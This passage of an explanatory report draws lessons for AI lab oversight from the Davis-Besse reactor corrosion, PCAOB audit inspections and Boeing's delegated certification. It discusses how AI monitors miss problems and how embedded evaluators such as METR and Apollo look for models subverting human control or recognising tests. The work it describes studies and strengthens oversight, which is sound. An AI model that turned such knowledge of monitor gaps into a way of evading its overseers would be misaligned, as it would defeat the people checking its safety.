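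If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, its core would probably have melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later made a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. Its inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. It rates plants green, white, yellow or red, using inspection findings and indicators that the plants' owners report themselves, such as unplanned power changes, safety system failures and cooling water leaks. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a General Accounting Office review for Congress, found that Davis-Besse had received only green ratings until workers discovered the hole. The case then went straight to red, which means high safety significance,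 according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The plant measured how much cooling water it was losing from unidentified sources. The NRC's limit was one gallon per minute:

| Period | Unidentified leakage, gallons per minute | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.06 or less | up to 6% |
| Mid-1998 to mid-1999 | up to 0.8 | up to 80% |
| After repairs in mid-1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 15% to 25% |

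Most of the 1998 increase in leakage came from a faulty relief valve, which hid the smaller leak in the head. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve, NRC inspectors judged that the company's efforts to reduce leakage had been effective. The new rate was below the limit and lower than the previous year's, but it was still at least two and a half times the rate before 1998, and the repaired valve could no longer explain the difference.

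The plant's staff also spent more and more time on the symptoms. They had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the reactor building's air coolers before 1998, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times in four years, and some contained rust. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. NRC inspectors noted the clogged filters in 1999 and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

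Labs have similar routine chores. If engineers keep restarting a monitor that crashes, or clear its backlog in bulk every Friday, the dashboard may stay green because of their work. Counting these workarounds would take little effort, and a rising count could reveal a failing safeguard before its official indicator changed.

The new oversight process made the signs at Davis-Besse harder to see. From spring 2000, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage, which was under the limit, no longer appeared in them. The restriction probably made the reports more useful in most cases, but it also removed the small, persistent anomalies that someone might have connected.

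The NRC also carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. The regional office was busy with plants that had known problems, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Sending inspectors where the indicators look worst makes sense if the indicators are right, but it leaves fewer people at the other plants to find out if they are wrong. An AI lab that reviews fewer transcripts from its best-behaved model takes the same risk, so it needs to choose a share of the transcripts it reviews at random, regardless of past results.

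Cracks at another plant eventually prompted the inspection. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. It based this decision partly on a risk estimate that GAO's consultants found to be badly flawed and too low. Even this estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts, but it did not prevent the delay because no rule specified how the NRC had to respond.

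### The regulator's review of itself

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage had been preventable, and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it. The NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up on experience elsewhere. The plant had not given safety problems enough attention. And the NRC had failed to use the information it had when assessing the plant.

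For more than 30 years, plants had reported corrosion from leaking cooling water. In 1993 the industry and the NRC considered almost exactly this kind of damage and judged it unlikely, because they expected someone to find a leak before it did much harm. The NRC thought it prudent for plants to consider more sensitive leak detectors, but none had installed a system designed to detect leaks in these tubes.

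Some people at the NRC also knew of test results showing that a leak too small for the plants' systems to measure directly could corrode steel at around four inches a year. At that rate, acid could get through a head as thick as the one at Davis-Besse in about 20 months. The leakage limit was a reasonable check on another problem, but the NRC had come to rely on it as a check on corrosion, and staying under one gallon per minute was no evidence that the steel was sound.

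The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two in November 2002, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004 GAO objected that the NRC had yet to carry out more than half of its planned actions and had not committed to checking whether they worked. GAO also recommended a method for spotting early signs of declining safety at plants. The NRC refused, saying that collecting the information for it would amount to managing the plants. GAO replied that the NRC would only have to analyse data for changes, without telling anyone how to run a plant.

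NRC staff also assess the Reactor Oversight Process as a whole every year and report to the agency's commissioners. They check, for example, whether inspectors completed the planned inspections and whether the agency decided on time how serious each finding was. Such checks can uncover a shortage of inspectors, which was part of the problem at Davis-Besse, but are much less likely to reveal that inspectors miss the significance of what they see. One of the two inspectors based at the plant said he would not have considered photographs of rust on the reactor head significant at the time.

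The NRC could run a planted test by giving inspectors the leak rates, cleaning records and photographs from an old case, without naming the plant, and counting how many ask for an investigation. A lab could do the same with transcripts from an incident that its monitors missed. Reviewers could then compare the oversight process's ratings with a known answer, as well as checking whether staff had followed the procedure.

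Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, after a two-year shutdown that cost about $640 million. The NRC says it was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems until 2009, after reviews that included 20 assessments by outside organisations.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers had expected no damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When seals came back eroded, the engineers investigated, found reasons to accept the damage, and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the next case of erosion easier to accept. Vaughan argued that most of the people involved were following the rules, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

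The start-ups at Texas City fit this description well. Operators repeatedly ran the tower above the range of its gauge, nothing terrible happened, and they came to treat the written procedure as optional. Davis-Besse fits in part. Cleaning the coolers did become normal, but some inspectors had never known that rust and boric acid were warning signs, so they needed training more than a reminder of the original standard.

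The idea applies to an AI lab only if the lab set a standard in advance, repeatedly departed from it without visible harm, and gradually decided that the departures were acceptable. A record of repeated mistakes is not enough. Public evidence rarely covers all three conditions.

Anthropic's accidental grading of written reasoning meets the first two conditions, since the company had a rule against it and broke the rule with several models. But Anthropic kept calling these incidents errors, so this looks more like a failure to fix a process than a change in what the company considered normal. Its release of Claude Opus 4.6 based on a staff survey comes closer to such a change, but Anthropic disclosed that its conclusion was more tenuous than before and wrote an extra risk report.

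There is also evidence against normalisation. For example, Anthropic froze its training environments for a month while it rebuilt their review, and an organisation that had fully normalised the problem would have carried on. Carlucci and colleagues describe a gradual loosening of controls that would be a good example of normalisation, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

The idea is also harder to apply to a lab than to NASA, because a lab often has good reasons to change its standards. A threshold written for last year's models may make little sense for this year's, so it matters when and why the lab changed it. Staff who raise an alert threshold after measuring that the monitor still catches planted problems are acting on evidence, but staff who raise it because alerts kept going off and nothing bad ever happened are reasoning as NASA's engineers did. A dated log of every exception and changed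 limit, with the evidence for each, would let an outsider distinguish the two cases.

### Gaming and hindsight

One objection to all these indicators is that people game them. At Texas City, the CSB found a "check the box" habit, in which staff ticked off steps they had not completed. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's records falsely indicated that workers had finished cleaning the reactor head in 2000.

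Taking an indicator out of the bonus formula does not necessarily help. When Texas City did this with the closure of process safety actions, the closure rate fell from 95% to 79%. It is impossible to tell from the closure rate alone whether staff did less of the work once it no longer affected their bonuses, or whether some of the earlier closures had existed only on paper.

Managers could have used a spot check to find out whether actions marked as closed were complete. If a separate team checks 50 of these actions and finds 10 incomplete, the true closure rate is about 76%, not the reported 95%. A lab could check its own safety actions in the same way, by trying to reproduce a vulnerability recorded as fixed. This takes more work than reading a dashboard, but 50 checks are enough to expose gaming on that scale.

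The other objection is that warnings look clear only in hindsight. Plants like Davis-Besse typically produce several hundred reports a month about conditions that need attention, and inspectors have time to follow up on only some of them. Investigators who know about the hole can pick out the reports that mattered. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had a disaster on this scale in 2005. Anyone who had treated those weaknesses as a prediction of such a disaster that year would have been wrong about the other four.

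Even the most striking warning at Texas City mostly restated the refinery's usual record of deaths. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In the previous 30 years, 23 workers had died there. If the deaths had been independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been about 68%, though it would be lower if several people tended to die at once. That record was alarming, but it did not point to an explosion that week or that year.

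Hindsight is less of a problem for a rule that someone could have written in advance. At Davis-Besse, such a rule could have been to investigate whenever unexplained leakage was more than double its usual level. It would have raised an alarm in 1998, and again after the 1999 repair removed the only obvious explanation for the leakage. To test the rule, the NRC would have to run it on the past records of the 69 similar reactors the country had at the time and count how often it raised an alarm at plants with nothing wrong.

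A lab can run the same kind of check on a proposed alarm before adopting it. If it plans to investigate whenever reviewers' average time per transcript falls by a third, it can apply that rule to two years of its own logs. Staff will learn to ignore the alarm if it would have gone off every other week, and the lab needs a different threshold or measure if it would not have gone off during any known incident.

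## How financial auditors are inspected, and outside assessors at AI labs

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts. Audits can get worse without investors noticing, because nearly all of them end in the same short letter of approval, however much work the auditor did. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors review the files from finished audits and judge whether the work recorded there supported the letter.

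In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies, partly to check the labs' safety claims. Inspectors of financial auditors have two decades more practice, but their latest results are hard to interpret, because finding fewer problems can mean either that the auditors have improved or that the inspectors have got worse.

### What counts as a deficient audit

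The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. It examines a sample of each firm's audits. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, is that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Ernst & Young audits they examined in 2025, in areas such as revenue and insurance reserves, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

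The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. An auditor who never checked whether a warehouse held the stock on the company's books has done a deficient audit even if all the stock is there. The deficiency rate is therefore a leading indicator that can reveal weak auditing before it lets an error through.

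Inspectors also criticise firms' systems of quality control. The PCAOB keeps these criticisms private at first and publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months, as it did in one case in March (PCAOB, 2026). A lab could accept the same terms from an outside assessor. It would have time to fix a weakness before attackers could read about it, and the threat of publication would give it a reason to do so.

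### Better audits or weaker inspections

At the largest firms, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency has fallen quickly:

| Year of inspection | Big Four firms | Six largest firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | – | – |
| 2023 | 26% | 34% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | – | – |

The rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) come from *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years. Thomson Reuters reported the rates for the six largest firms, and the PCAOB reported the rates for all firms.

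Kramer doubts that audits improved this much, but luck is also an unlikely explanation. Ernst & Young went from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three, and he puts the odds of a drop that large happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%.

Kramer suspects that the inspector has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The PCAOB published a study of the 2024 improvement but nothing comparable about the larger one in 2025. The previous year's Big Four reports all had the same date, but the latest range from 21 May to 22 July 2026, with Ernst & Young's last. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, so Kramer thinks some may have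 persuaded the board to remove findings that its inspectors had proposed. The process is confidential, and he acknowledges that he is speculating.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2025, before the new members joined, the board's acting chair told Thomson Reuters that he was certain the largest firms' rates would fall again, though he could not say by how much. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have been in the inspectors' own results. The PCAOB also continued to find many problems elsewhere. According to Flook, the deficiency rates at BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two of the six largest firms, were 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined. But high rates at other firms cannot rule out favourable treatment of the most influential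 firms, which is what Kramer suspects.

Comparisons over longer periods or with other countries don't settle the matter. The Big Four's rate fell slowly through the 2010s and then rose sharply, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Worldwide, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, but other countries' inspectors may use different methods.

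The PCAOB could count the findings at each stage, from the inspectors' first comments through the draft to the published report, to see where the number falls. If it fell mostly between the draft and the published report, either the firms had good objections or the board gave in too easily, and reading the objections could show which. If the inspectors wrote fewer comments to begin with, the PCAOB could test the inspectors on old audit files with known deficiencies. A lab can keep the same counts as safety findings move from its evaluators to its published risk report.

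### Why the rate does not describe all audits

Inspectors choose many of the audits they examine because the company or the audit looks risky, and they focus on the riskiest parts of each file. The Center for Audit Quality warns that inspection results may therefore not represent a firm's audits overall or be comparable from year to year.

If a share s of the inspected audits is high-risk, and the deficiency rates are h for high-risk audits and o for ordinary ones, then on average:

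inspected rate = s × h + (1 − s) × o

Suppose a firm has 200 high-risk audits, 30% of which are deficient, and 800 ordinary audits, 5% of which are deficient, so its true deficiency rate is 10%. If inspectors examine 54 high-risk audits and 10 ordinary ones, they will find a rate of about 26%. If they examine 24 high-risk audits and 40 ordinary ones the next year, they will find a rate of about 14%. The rate they find has nearly halved, although the audits are no better. Kramer therefore wants Congress to ask whether the PCAOB changed how it selected audits between 2024 and 2025.

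The PCAOB also picks some audits at random, and a deficiency rate based only on these would represent all of a firm's audits. But a small random sample gives an imprecise estimate. If inspectors found no deficiencies in 10 random audits, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). A lab that reviews mostly suspicious transcripts has the same problem, so it should report the results of its random sample separately and make that sample large enough to give a useful estimate.

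### Workload, partner time, turnover and training

Inspections happen after an audit is finished, but a firm can track audit quality indicators while there is still time to add people to the audit. These indicators measure the conditions in which auditors work, such as their hours, the time partners spend on an audit, staff turnover and training.

Some evidence supports using workload as an indicator. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed more than 700 auditors. On average, the auditors worked five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it in the busiest season. Lopez and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, found more signs of managed earnings in companies' accounts when their auditors had more work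 concentrated in the busy season.

These studies don't show that a firm could use workload to predict which audits will fail. Auditors' opinions about their own work may be wrong, and managed earnings are only indirect evidence of a poor audit. Other indicators are harder to interpret. A partner may spend many hours on an audit because she supervises closely or because the audit is in trouble. High turnover can leave a team short of experience, but a firm with no turnover may be keeping people it should have let go.

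In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made larger firms publish measures of this kind, including workload, partner and manager involvement, training and staff retention. The PCAOB withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the SEC had decided whether to approve it. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to identify what could go wrong with their audits, monitor their own controls and assess every year whether the system works. The SEC approved the standard in September 2024, but the PCAOB later postponed its start from December 2025 to December 2026.

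A lab could track the number of transcripts each reviewer handles per week, the share of flagged cases a senior researcher reads, safety staff turnover, and the training reviewers receive before working on a new model. It could also learn much faster than audit researchers can which of these measures matter, because it can use planted tests to see how often its reviewers miss problems. For example, it could randomly assign reviewers to 300 or 500 transcripts a week and compare their detection rates.

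### The terms of the assessors' access

Until recently, outside organisations often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, explains why this is inadequate in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can cause harm inside the lab long before its release, and the risk depends on the lab's procedures as well as on the model. For example, someone who tests only the finished model cannot tell whether the lab's monitors cover every internal use of the model.

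On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the six-person METR team has company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analyses.

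OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later. Two of them will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed:

- Apollo Research will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether evaluations can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR chooses what to investigate within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

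Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, a company that specialises in analysing models' internal activity, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

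| Arrangement | People and time | Main restriction on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions and must attest to what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

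Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their full written reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

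The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps some of the most useful findings from the public, because those models may be the lab's most capable. But OpenAI's board committee on safety and security will receive the full report, and if it acts on the findings, it has more influence than outside readers to get changes made.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits on its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The attestation requirement could keep one employee's misunderstanding from causing mistakes, but it also makes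 candid interviews less useful. Staff may be cautious anyway, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

This access falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, and Transluce says so of its own terms. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Four months of work could therefore end without a clear answer, and a lab should not present that result as reassuring.

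Payment is less of a problem than in auditing, where companies pay the firms that check them. METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot either. The labs do provide free computing, however. Assessors also depend on the labs for access, which may matter more than money because an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the lab.

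The assessors may also have to wait before they publish. OpenAI's announced protocols include disclosure periods, which could give the company time to fix a vulnerability. METR published its first long assessment of Anthropic one week after its work there ended.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

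The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score of Anthropic's best models had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later increase.

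Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, much as it had with the staff survey about Opus 4.6.

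METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the differences in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below "a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

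Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the wording understated the acceleration by making a figure close to the line sound safely below it. At BP, bad news similarly disappeared from reports as they moved up to the chief executive. To catch this, an assessor needs to see the internal version as well as the public one.

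The distinction mattered because it affected a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress really was twice as fast, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about eight months.

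### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

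That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help its competitors do the same. But METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The problem is worse because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check whether that is so.

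The number of redactions is a poor measure of a lab's openness. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole document. Anthropic removed nothing, but that review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more that Anthropic might want to keep secret. A better measure is how many of an assessor's main conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see.

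### What an assessor can find out about a lab's oversight

An assessor who searches for problems independently can help a lab estimate how many its monitors miss. Suppose that monitors find 60 real problems in a training run, METR finds 40 by its own methods, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitors caught 30 of METR's 40, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. The total number of problems is then approximately:

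total = monitors' findings × assessor's findings / findings on both lists

This gives 80 problems, of which 10 are on neither list. The estimate assumes that METR is no more likely to find a problem the monitors found than one they missed. But both will probably find the obvious problems and miss the well-hidden ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than this estimate and the monitors' detection rate lower. The calculation also works only if METR searches before it sees what the monitors flagged.

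OpenAI's agreement with METR could support this kind of comparison, because METR will have the transcripts and the monitoring records. Transluce is better placed to find tests that no longer work, since it can read models' full reasoning and look for signs that they recognise the tests. METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered the pace of research and the accuracy of a risk report, but it could not have shown how the unreleased models behave because, according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try them.

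An assessor can find a weak safeguard in a single visit, but has to return and repeat the same measurement to learn whether it is getting weaker. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If Transluce then finds more problems, the cause could be the broader access rather than worse safeguards. Transluce could avoid this ambiguity by repeating part of the first assessment under the original conditions.

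### Who checks the assessor

A lab can use the same two lists to test the assessor. In the example above, METR found 30 of the 60 problems that the monitors had caught, so its own detection rate would be about 50%. A lab's board could also have someone plant a few known problems in the records before an assessor arrives. If the assessor missed most of them, a report with few findings would be weak evidence that the lab has few problems.

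Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence rather than only check what companies say.

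The November assessment met this standard only partly. METR disclosed its method, its uncertainty and where redactions mattered, but not most of its best evidence. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public. Labs could also give a sealed copy to a regulator or, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's report, to a board committee.

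Assessors also bring security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for paid access to public AI models in March, and had tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It called the incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An assessor that stores a lab's secrets needs outsiders to check its security as well as its conclusions.

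The PCAOB inspects audit firms, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB, but the people at each level may have ties to those below. Kramer notes that the PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from Ernst & Young, the firm with the largest improvement. Kramer has no evidence that any of them helped it, and asks only whether they stayed out of decisions about their former employer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are worth having because assessors and labs recruit from the same small group of experts.

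### Internal audit and the Illinois law

Many large companies also have an internal audit department. Its staff are employees who check whether the company's controls work, but they report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. They can see confidential evidence all year without negotiating over access. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) argues that such a department could give an AI lab's board a more accurate picture of risk and give whistleblowers a contact. It also warns that the department can end up serving senior management's interests.

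Internal auditors would be well suited to routine checks that outsiders don't visit often enough to do. They could run planted tests, compare draft risk reports with published ones, and try to reproduce vulnerabilities that staff have marked as fixed. The board could decide their pay and promotion to limit the risk of capture. The profession's standards also require someone from outside the company to review an internal audit department at least every five years. An AI lab should probably arrange these reviews more often, since its models and monitors can change several times a year.

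So far, most of the outside assessors' access depends on the labs' consent. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will change this for the large AI developers it covers by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind.

How much these audits reveal will depend on what the auditors test. An auditor who only confirms that a lab has monitors and follows its written policy could approve a lab whose monitors miss half of all serious problems. Planting problems and tracking them through to a human decision would reveal those misses. Repeating that test each year would also give Illinois a measure that, unlike the PCAOB's deficiency rate, does not change merely because the auditor picked easier cases or searched less carefully.

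## Pressure on safety staff: Boeing and OpenAI

Outside assessors may spend a few weeks or months at a lab. The rest of the time, the people who judge whether a model is safe to release work for the company that wants to release it. Aircraft certification in the United States has relied on a similar arrangement for decades, and the Boeing employees involved have answered several surveys about the pressure they feel. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly since 2024, and in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers for reasons they dispute.

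### What counts as capture

Pressure can lead to capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review. A reviewer who feels pressure but still blocks an unsafe release has not been captured. Capture can also happen without pressure, for example if a reviewer shares a bonus and a launch date with the product team and gradually adopts its view of what matters.

Managers who overrule a safety objection may honestly disagree with it. If so, they can give reasons that address the evidence, and they will sometimes accept an objection even when it is expensive. A team that lacks staff or computing power finishes late or skips tests, and more resources should fix this, whereas a captured team would keep approving releases however large it was. In an ordinary reorganisation, the old team's duties, budget, unfinished cases and right to object all move elsewhere. If the right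 to object is lost, oversight has weakened, whatever the purpose of the change.

Captured reviewers make mistakes that mostly favour the people they review, while tired or overworked reviewers should also block some harmless releases. This difference is hard to measure from outcomes, because a dangerous release may cause visible harm but there is rarely proof that a delay was unnecessary. A lab could instead look for it by giving a sample of old cases to reviewers who have no stake in them and don't know what the first reviewers decided.

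### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, but it delegates much of the work. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of a manufacturer's employees approves designs, witnesses tests and inspects aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an FAA expert panel, says Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members. They must do this work independently of Boeing, which pays them.

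Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that such units routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft. Many members also work as Boeing's own experts. In a 2016 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that a conflict can arise when employees develop a technical proposal and then approve it, according to a Wall Street Journal story that a pilots' forum reposted as *From WSJ*.

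The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, had pushed the planes' noses down. Members of Boeing's unit had approved the final design after a change that made the software much riskier, according to Aviacionaldia's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021).

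### What unit members said about pressure

| Survey | Who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2016 | More than 520 unit members | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 members | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| FAA, May to July 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 people, in interviews | 11 people raised concerns | – |
| Integrity Lab, for Boeing, May 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 members | 13.9% | 24.1% |

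Boeing ran the 2016 survey four months before the FAA certified the first 737 MAX and almost two years before the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says that a whistleblower gave the survey to Congress. Of the respondents who had felt undue pressure, 80% had felt it in more than one situation. They named heavy workload, tight schedules and their dual role among the causes, so a lack of resources was probably part of the problem.

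At a 2019 hearing, a member of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%. Muilenburg emphasised that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But people who know how to report a problem can still be afraid to do it.

The survey was an early warning that Boeing could have acted on. It does not show that pressure caused the flaws in MCAS, because it apparently covered members across Boeing's commercial aircraft programmes and asked about their experience, not about particular approvals.

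The FAA's 2021 interviews led it to open a review of Boeing. According to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, the agency reported that 35% of those it asked had raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Because there were only 32 interviews, the true share could have been from about 20% to 52%, even if the FAA chose the people at random.

The fall from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in 2022 may partly reflect differences between the surveys. Boeing ran the first one itself, while an outside firm ran the second with questions it had developed with the FAA. The 2019 figure is also uncertain, since AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives it as 44%.

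Non-response adds more doubt. The true share would have been 24% in 2019 and 10% in 2022 if nobody who ignored the survey had met interference, and 64% and 39% if all of them had. The ranges for the two years overlap, so non-response could in principle explain the whole improvement. That would take an extreme case, though, and about half of the members asked in 2022 said that interference was becoming less of a problem.

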